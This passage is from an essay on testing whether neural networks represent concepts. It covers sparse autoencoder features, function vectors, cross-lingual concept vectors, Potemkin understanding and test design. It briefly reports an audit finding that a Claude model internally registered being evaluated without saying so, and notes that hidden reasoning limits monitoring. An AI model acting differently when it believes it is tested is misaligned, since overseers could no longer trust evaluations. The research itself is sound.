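The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In one set of features from the largest model, inserting the words raised the mean activation from about 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts. But a few very active features dominate these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning texts.

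### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues tested the features that had not responded to inserted words with the help of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It received texts that activated a feature strongly and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Texts with the pattern but no reasoning. These succeeded if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning texts.
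- Paraphrases of the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most. These succeeded if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if three of each kind had succeeded. It then judged whether the feature was genuinely for reasoning. None of the 248 tested in the three main models passed, and neither did any of the 117 tested in the other three.

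One feature seemed to respond to words such as "separately" and "individually". It was active on a text about packing china, in which the writer wraps the plates separately and cushions the cups individually. Another feature was active on a solution that uses "I need to" phrases to announce each step in working out how many of Jane's 7 stickers remain after she gives away 4. It was not active on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without those phrases, but was active on a text about someone who stocked a break room with coffee and "thoroughly" organised the power cables under some desks.

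Such counterexamples were fairly easy to find. Of the features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed only one or two, so at least three of the first ten texts of each kind succeeded.

It is less clear that the texts were fair tests. Working out how to pack china safely is planning, which Wang and colleagues count as a kind of reasoning. The sticker paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but no longer shows someone working through it, so a feature for that activity might reasonably not activate. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples used in its verdict.

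Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features in one model. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. This is weak evidence about what the features represent, because many directions can disrupt a model when amplified strongly.

They limit their conclusion to single features. A network could still represent reasoning through a combination of many features, none of which would pass the tests alone.

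### Failures caused by the autoencoder

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages. Human raters can check whether the new passages are fair examples.

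Raters who did not know which passages had failed to activate a feature then compared 62 of the failures with the original passages. They judged 79% of the failures and 83% of the passages that had activated the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, so bad examples did not cause most of the failures.

Only about 6% of the features did this badly, whereas every feature that Gemini tested failed. But Tian and colleagues did not ask for passages that would make the feature fail, and similar passages often share words. A detector of the word "watermelon" would pass, since almost any new passage about watermelons contains the word. Their test finds features that miss good examples, but it can't rule out that a feature responds only to a word.

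A feature can also disappear after a paraphrase because of how the autoencoder selects features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders that score every feature and keep only the k highest. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, rare features stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time when k was 32, but only 49.7% when k was 128.

Features become less reliable when the autoencoder keeps more of them, because the additional features have scores close to the cutoff, where a slight change lets another feature outscore them. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the activations nearest the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Training the autoencoder to keep the original features' scores above those of their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

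In such cases, the network's own representation may hardly have changed. But this probably explains few of the failures that Ma and colleagues found, because they paraphrased the texts that activated the feature most strongly, usually well above any cutoff.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the problem was more basic, because autoencoders usually process one token at a time. They trained one on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over each passage of 32 to 512 tokens so that a single word has less influence. They then looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. For each kind, they had a language model rewrite 100 test passages twice, once keeping the reasoning but removing the words that usually signal it, and once keeping those words but removing the reasoning.

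The backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages rewritten without the usual words, such as "wait", while the corresponding features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the token-level features, because the rewriting specifically targeted words that activated them. Even so, the network's activations evidently contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on those words, and a token-level autoencoder can miss it.

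The improved features were still far from reliable. Wang and colleagues also averaged two rates: the share of passages detected when only the reasoning remained, and the share rejected when only the words remained. A feature that never responded would score 50%, because it would detect none of the first group and reject all of the second. The token-level autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and variants of the new method scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

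### Function vectors and concept vectors

Researchers can avoid autoencoders by working with the network's own parts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) does this to test whether language models represent a relation, such as being opposites, the same way when the question format changes.

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold" and "big → small", it continues "clean →" with "dirty". Earlier researchers found that a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, largely produce this ability. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding it to the model's internal state while it processes another prompt can make the model perform the same task, so many researchers took function vectors to represent the relation itself.

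Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. For each relation, they had 50 prompts with open-ended questions in English, 50 with open-ended questions in French, and 50 with multiple-choice questions in English. They gave all 1,050 prompts to four models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

They ranked the heads in two ways. Activation patching measures a head's causal effect. The researchers spoil the examples in a prompt, for instance by changing them to "house → cold" and "eagle → small", so that the model can no longer work out the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure the change in the probability of the right answer:

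effect = P("dirty" | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | spoiled prompt)

The sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest average effects is the function vector.

Representational similarity analysis measures a head's stability instead. Opiełka and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts, about 550,000 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A head scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format. The researchers call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

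The two rankings had almost none of their top heads in common:

| Model | Shared heads among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The rankings aren't unrelated, though. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten, not 28.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone do not explain the difference.

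Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, partly because the method selects heads for this property. They also kept some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that function vectors contain no representation of the relation that is linearly accessible in the same way across formats. The similarities don't establish this. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a part f that depends only on the format and a part c that depends only on the relation. If f is three times as long as c and all the different parts are at right angles, the cosine similarities are

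same format, different relations: 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

same relation, different formats: 1² / (3² + 1²) = 0.1

The first value matches the reported 0.90, and the second corresponds to nearly a right angle, even though the part of each vector that represents the relation is the same in every format. Researchers could look for such a part by subtracting each format's average vector before comparing vectors across formats.

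Another of their experiments suggests that function vectors do share something across formats. Inserting a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. The most effective heads again included several of the original function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. In the other direction, the largest increase was only 0.02.

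### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested each vector's effect on a model's answers by using prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt contains three English antonym pairs, then two translations from English to French, and ends with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the model's state to see whether the model would switch to the antonym task.

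This table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts raises tokens that appear to be the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raises an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts begin with one, as in "(b)". No other token gains more than about one point. The concept vector raises "sweet" in all three cases.

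Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had a larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these varied less with the format.

The concept vector might still represent "English antonym" rather than "antonym" in general. To check this, the researchers mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. A concept vector from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector therefore seems to strengthen the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language.

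### Why the more stable vector steers less

A concept should have a strong causal effect and stay stable across formats, but in these results neither vector does both. The function vector has a strong effect, but that effect changes with the format, so the vector is closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than to "antonym". The concept vector is more stable, but it has hardly any effect on a prompt without examples. Inserting the outputs of its heads also doesn't restore performance on a task when researchers corrupt the examples. The model may therefore make little use of the concept vector in ordinary tasks, which would count against calling it a representation at all.

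Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads apply it, or the concept-vector heads may belong to a separate backup mechanism. Disabling the concept-vector heads could help distinguish the two. Under the first explanation, the function-vector heads' outputs should change. Under the second, disabling the concept-vector heads should have little effect unless the function-vector heads are disabled too. Both sets lie in similar layers, which leaves less room for one to feed into the other.

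The division of labour would not be surprising, because whatever directly produces the answer must depend on the format. When asked for the opposite of "salty", a model has to output "sweet" in one format and a bracket and a letter in another. Activation patching selects heads that can restore the answer on their own, so it tends to pick heads close to the output step. It can miss a representation that many heads share, since replacing one of them would have little effect.

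### Averaging a concept over five languages

Researchers can find a representation that is both stable and causally effective by looking at a different point in the prompt. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether language models represent things such as books and lemons independently of language. They mainly studied Llama 2 7B, using prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate.

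In their first experiment, one prompt asked for the word for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and another asked for "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the internal state at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
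| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The model apparently determines the output language before it determines what to name. In the late layers, the state at the last token encodes both, so copying it transfers both Italian and the concept of a book. Similarly, the function vector from French prompts brought French words with it.

This experiment leaves two possibilities open. The model may represent "book" separately from any language, or it may have a German version of the concept, a Spanish version and so on, and translate between them. To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states from five prompts about the same thing, each with a different pair of languages. If each state is the sum of a part z_C for the concept and a part z_i for the language, the average is

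(1/5) Σᵢ (z_C + z_i) = z_C + (1/5) Σᵢ z_i

The part that represents the concept stays the same. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model should have trouble translating.

This time the researchers took the states at the last token of the word to be translated, not at the end of the prompt. In the French-to-Chinese prompt, they replaced the states at the word for "lemon" with the average, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability, higher than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit did not come just from averaging more examples. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

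Chinese was also one of the five input languages, which weakens the comparison because one of the averaged states came from reading the Chinese word for "book". That state may have helped the model produce the same word, and leaving it out would give a cleaner test.

A further experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem in English and French. They inserted averaged states into a prompt for a definition instead of a translation. For the English and French definitions, they averaged only states from words in other languages. Llama 2 7B wrote definitions that were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word directly, or closer. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts.

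This is better evidence for a concept than the translation result alone, because the same representation works in two languages and on two tasks. It also shows that a stable representation can have causal effects. At the word itself, the model represents what the word refers to in a way that depends little on language, and later steps use that representation. At the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, the representation also includes the form of that answer. Opiełka and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the prompt, so their results don't rule out causal effects from stable representations elsewhere.

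The shared representation may not be neutral between languages. Earlier work found that decoding Llama 2's middle layers into words often produces English words, even if the prompt contains none. A representation that stays close to the English word could pass all of these tests. Dumas and colleagues also used only simple concepts, many of them things one can picture. They did not test words that may have no equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature).

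### Honesty and deception in five languages

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extended the stability test to 1,036 pairs of opposites, most of them abstract, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 2,000 short texts, half for each side, in five languages and ten genres. The researchers averaged a model's activations over the texts for each side and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction.

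The directions worked well in new languages. When the researchers left one language out, the direction computed from the other four separated the two sides in that language with a median AUC of at least 0.997. Adding a direction to a model's activations also changed its answers in the expected way for most pairs.

They also placed the same stories in five different prompts, for example as a message from the user or as the model's own answer. In Qwen3-8B, the resulting directions had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97. These directions were far more alike than the function vectors that were nearly at right angles, but the change of format was also much milder. The story stayed the same, the researchers measured activations only on its words, and the model did not have to answer in a new form.

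Surviving translation also doesn't rule out every proxy. The language models that wrote the stories had to keep everything except the concept the same, but stories about deception may still have a darker tone in all five languages. A direction for tone would then work just as well in a new language. To check the directions on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched chat conversations and web pages for passages that strongly matched each one. For every pair, they found at least one passage that another language model accepted as a correct example. But a direction for tone could also find some stories of deception. Cheerful stories about successful liars and sad stories about honest people would be a harder test, because the stories about deception would then have the lighter tone.

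## What can a failed or a passed test prove?

If researchers test the direction for deception on cheerful stories about successful liars and it fails to pick them out, the direction may represent dark tone rather than deception. But the stories may also be so subtle that the model missed the lies, in which case the failure is hardly evidence about the direction. If the direction does pick them out, it may still track some other property of the stories, such as one character knowing more than another.

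How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | concept) / P(result | proxy)

The odds are the probability that the network has the concept divided by the probability that it has a particular proxy. If a network with the concept would pass an awkward task 60% of the time and a network with the proxy would pass it 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, cutting them by only about half. If a network with the concept would instead pass 99% of the time, and the proxy's rate stayed at 10%, a failure would divide the odds by 90.

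Nobody knows how often a system with the concept would fail a real test, or how often one without it would pass, but researchers can try to find out.

### Knowing something without showing it

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists put on a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands.

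The same reasoning can confirm a failure. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but its vocal tract may be the reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much an awkward task format affects test results. They tested each ability in two ways on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the more demanding version, it had to read both sentences and answer "1"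 or "2" to say which was more grammatical.

Models generally did better with the direct comparison. Some did little better than guessing when they had to answer the question. For abilities scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap as

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))

where a is the accuracy on the less demanding version and b the accuracy on the more demanding one. They then checked whether the gap was smaller in larger models:

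| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Choose from a list | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between two answers | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
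| Recognising grammatical sentences | Answer "1" or "2" | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

A 7-billion-parameter model also showed two of these abilities earlier in its training when the format was less demanding. A failure by a small or partly trained model is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure by a large, fully trained one. But the grammar result is only just significant, and the Pythia family of models showed little change with size on several tasks.

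The puzzles show how making a test easier can hide a model's failure. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Small models ranked the right answers slightly above the tempting ones, so they passed when the test offered only those two choices. They ranked other, odd answers above both, but the two-way test didn't include those answers.

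### When an excuse is good enough

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that a model lacks the ability. A model can also fail because the test format is awkward or because it has too little computation. They describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". After a few rounds it favoured the wrong answer, "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct one, "glow sticks", even though its weights and the sentence were unchanged.

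A third cause is interference inside the network. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic people do with hours on a clock. It learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new problems until further training removed those answers.

A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions of activations to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output.

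There are so many possible excuses that a determined defender could explain away any failure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that people who blame failures on performance limits need independent evidence of those limits, and rarely provide it even for humans.

A dispute about analogies shows that a poor test result can have more than one explanation. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve problems such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool.

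Researchers can test whether trouble with counting explains the failure by giving the model the position of every letter. If it then solves the analogies, counting was the obstacle. If it still fails, that explanation is much weaker. They can also ask the model to count positions without any analogy. If it counts well, poor counting can't explain why it fails the analogies.

Firestone's best example of a genuine failure comes from image networks. Researchers trained nine of them to judge simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but scored at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. Poor visual acuity could not explain this, and neither could the response options, since people and machines chose between the same two answers. The researchers concluded that feedforward networks, in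 which information flows only from input to output, have a basic difficulty with same-different relations.

But that conclusion covered far more than the nine networks tested. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later argued from a case study of visual reasoning that feedback connections might not be necessary after all. Training matters too. Most image networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", but networks trained on pictures whose texture didn't help identify the object learned to go by shape. Similarly, in the orbit experiments, changing how a transformer received positions changed how well it represented force.

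A test that teaches a network something new can also fail because the teaching went wrong. Fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge that researchers hope to find, as it seems to have done with knowledge of force, or researchers may use too few examples or unsuitable settings. They can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the network, with the same settings and number of examples, on a task that depends on something the network is already known to represent. If that also fails, the procedure is probably at fault.

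### Choosing the links and the comparison group

Researchers also choose which links to test. Someone can have the concept "dog" without knowing that adult dogs have 42 teeth, so a network that lacks this link may still have the concept. "Has legs" is a better choice, but no sharp line separates the links that matter from the rest.

A model's failure to derive a law from data is easy to overrate as evidence that it lacks the concept. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that people usually learn a concept from others and can use it without retracing its discovery. A physics student can understand force without being able to work out Newton's law from a table of positions. The language models that received coordinates and ten unlabelled force values faced a similar problem, and most people who learned about force at school would probably do badly at it.

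The obvious remedy is to give people the same test. Lovering and Pavlick, who invented classes such as "dax" and "slup", showed 150 people three examples of each of the 18 classes and asked them to label new pictures. The majority answer matched the intended class only 63% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. People often confused classes that differed only in whether the outlines were clean or fuzzy, so a network that made only those mistakes would have done no worse than they did.

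A fair comparison between people and networks requires similar preparation as well as the same pictures. The networks in that experiment learned from 1,000 examples of each class, not three, so their higher scores don't show that they learn better than people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

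Researchers sometimes have to give a network the same physical limits as people. Firestone describes a study that added a simulated retina to image networks before attacking them with noise. The retina blurred the images, so the noise still had to work after blurring. Noise that made the networks label a cat "dog" also made people see a dog when the picture appeared briefly.

Critics of AI systems have tended to examine the machine's score far more closely than the human one, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The failure rate among people who clearly have the concept can be used in Bayes's rule as a rough estimate of how often a system with the concept would fail the task. The estimate is rough because people and networks have different limits. A person may forget the beginning of a long question, while a language model may struggle with the spelling of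 a word that it receives as a single token.

### Verdicts on features and verdicts on networks

Even a well-controlled failure is evidence only about the part of the network that was tested. If unit 150 doesn't respond when the scene network receives a photograph of a flying wing, the unit probably isn't a general aeroplane detector. But another unit, or a direction that combines many units, might respond correctly. The transformer that learned modular addition had memorised answers and a general method at the same time, so a researcher who found only the memorised part would have underestimated the network.

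Probes complicate this further, because a test that uses one judges the network and the probe together, as in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment.

| What researchers tested | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | The claim that this feature represents the concept | Whether the network uses the feature |
| A probe on the activations | The claim that this kind of probe can read the property | Whether the network or the probe worked out the property |
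| The network's own answers | The claim that the network can apply the concept under these conditions | Which part of the network is responsible |

Before concluding that a network lacks a concept because one feature failed, researchers need to rule out other explanations. They could first check whether the network's output is right on the altered task. If it is, they could zero the failed feature and run the task again. If the answers are still right, something else in the network must be producing them. A search for single units could easily miss a distributed concept, like the more stable concept vectors built from several attention heads.

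Someone who accepts Fodor's atomism would add that even a network with no such link anywhere may still have the concept.

### Two proxies for mass

Now suppose that a network passes. Imagine a feature that seems to represent mass, although it might follow either volume or weight. Volume is V = m/ρ, where m is mass and ρ is density, and weight is W = mg, where g is the strength of gravity. Researchers give the network these problems:

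| Problem | Right answer | If the feature follows volume | If the feature follows weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which has more mass, a 1-litre iron ball or a 2-litre one? | The 2-litre ball | Right | Right |
| 2. Which of the two is harder to set moving on smooth ice? | The 2-litre ball | Right | Right |
| 3. Do two 1-litre iron balls together have more mass than one 3-litre iron ball? | No | Right | Right |
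| 4. Which has more mass, a 1-litre iron ball or a 2-litre wooden one? | The iron ball | Wrong | Right |

The first three problems all use iron on Earth, although they include a new inference and a new combination. With ρ and g fixed, volume and weight are both proportional to mass, so more problems of this kind would not separate any of the three. The wooden ball changes ρ, which separates volume from mass.

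Weight is a broader proxy for mass here than volume is, and only a change in gravity exposes it. A 10-kilogram iron block on the Moon weighs about 16 newtons, while a 4-kilogram one on Earth weighs about 39, so a feature that follows weight would lead the network to pick the wrong block as having more mass. A feature that follows volume would give the right answer, because both blocks are iron. Passing this test therefore doesn't guarantee passing the others, even though it looks harder.

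Even a network that got all five problems right might be following something other than mass. The number of protons and neutrons in an object is proportional to its mass to within about 1%, and hardly anyone would object to a network using that number instead. Additional tests should rule out proxies whose failures would matter, and each new test should change something that earlier tests kept the same.

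No finite set of tests can rule out every proxy. For Yetman, a representation enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes even in situations the system never meets. Researchers can test only some of those situations.

Researchers can, however, check whether a test is too easy. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building systems that clearly lack the ability in question and showing that they produce the same outputs. For the mass problems, such a system could be a program that only compares volumes. It would pass the first three, so passing those doesn't show that a network distinguishes mass from volume.

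### What probes and interventions can add

Looking inside the network reduces reliance on its answers, but the tools for doing so can detect a feature that the network doesn't compute. Suppose unit a is 1 when a shape is round, unit b is 1 when it is red, and the network never combines them. A probe with a hidden layer can still learn to detect shapes that are round or red but not both, by computing |a − b| itself. A linear probe can't, because no straight line separates the (a, b) values (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

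That is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, though these can mislead too. With 512 activations and 500 training pictures, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its score is informative only on new pictures, and only when compared with the score of the same kind of probe trained on raw inputs or on an untrained network's activations. The probe for force in the orbit experiment met this standard because it did much better on the trained network's activations than on the raw inputs.

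Ablation and steering test whether the network uses what a probe reads, but they can push a network into states that it never normally enters. Take two units, a and b, that are both 1 for pictures of dogs and both 0 for all other pictures. Suppose a later layer computes part of its score for "cat" as

5 · max(0, b − a)

In ordinary use, a and b are always equal, so this part is always zero and training may leave it in place. If researchers set a to zero while the network processes an image of a dog, this part becomes 5 and the network may answer "cat". The intervention has activated a connection that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour, but the researchers might wrongly conclude that the network had been using a to rule out cats.

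Replacing unit a's value with its value from a picture without a dog would cause the same error, since that value is also 0. Replacing both units together avoids the error. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which units belong together, so researchers should check whether the altered state resembles states that occur naturally. They should also compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size and, where they can, predict the specific new answer, as in the swap of Texas for California.

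Removing something can also mislead us about what it did. *Map Users and Mapmakers* argues that a model that fails without its memory may still have the ability but lack something it needs to use it. The failure therefore doesn't show that the memory performed the task, just as needing paper for long division doesn't show that the paper does the arithmetic.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, which is why a few exam questions are enough to show that a person understands something. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

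They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all of S correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model may answer all of S correctly and still interpret the concept in a way that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin story. It has the same structure as Boge's functional concept proxy, with S as the tasks on which the proxy succeeds.

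They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. Each model first defined a concept. It then had to judge examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they did much worse:

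| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues defined the first rate as twice the share of wrong answers, so that a model that got half of these questions right by guessing would have a rate of 1.

The results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply a concept. It is less certain that the models misunderstood concepts in ways that people never do, because the study didn't give the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues instead judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not have made the same mistakes, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct judgements before crediting a model with understanding,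 and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly.

Their definition is also very strict. It implies that a person who passes the keystone will never misjudge an example, but everyone sometimes misjudges examples.

In Mancoridis and colleagues' opening example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. They say no person would give this combination of answers, but someone who had to write the line immediately, without revising it, might. The model's last answer suggests that it could recognise rhymes, so the failure may have been one of performance.

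To test whether the models were at least self-consistent, the researchers had them produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. The average inconsistency was 0.22 on the same scale, where 1 means guessing, so the models' judgments contradicted their earlier answers about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length.

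An automated version started from exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, the model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The average rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a disagreement means either the answer or the grade was wrong. But a wrong grade can be a slip, and a model told to make an answer wrong may fail to do so.

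The two measures of self-agreement also give conflicting results. Gemini 2.0 had a low inconsistency score, 0.09, but the highest rate on the automated test, 0.86. Claude 3.5 had an inconsistency score of 0.61 and a rate of 0.36 on the automated test. Across the nine models compared, the two measures are correlated at about −0.5, so they can't both be measuring a single tendency to hold incoherent concepts.

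The results for reasoning models give some idea of what might change with newer systems. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but it still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong after defining the concept correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026. A new test would be more informative if people also did the tasks under the same conditions.

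### Why nobody can list all the links

Researchers have to rely on a sample of tests because they cannot list everything a feature is linked to. The analysis that traced the step from Dallas to Texas used 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Checking them all at a million pairs per second would take about 14 years, and a link between two features may depend on what else is active.

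Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team had moved its focus to safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and translating activations into text was more practical. The team already uses such translations to monitor models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

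Lindsey also explains why researchers can't just read a model's written reasoning instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so more of the links it uses may never appear in its text.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. These are decisions about where to spend effort, and they don't prove that a full account is impossible. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the apparent confusion. A commentary on the essay, *I Can See Everything*, calls the work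 important but some reactions to it overblown.

Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron does would not show which links the network can make. For example, knowing that one neuron responds to dogs and another to legs doesn't show whether the network can infer legs from the presence of a dog. Researchers would also still have to decide which links the concept ought to have.

### A checklist for a test

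For now, then, researchers have to choose a few tests well. The following steps use unit 150 as an example:

1. **State the prediction in advance.** Name the concept, the rival proxy and the result that each predicts. If the unit detects aeroplanes, it should respond to a flying wing, and if it detects winged tubes, it should not.
2. **Include human and untrained baselines.** Show the same photographs to people for the same purpose, and run the same measurements on a network with random weights. If possible, add a simple detector of winged tubes to check that it fails.
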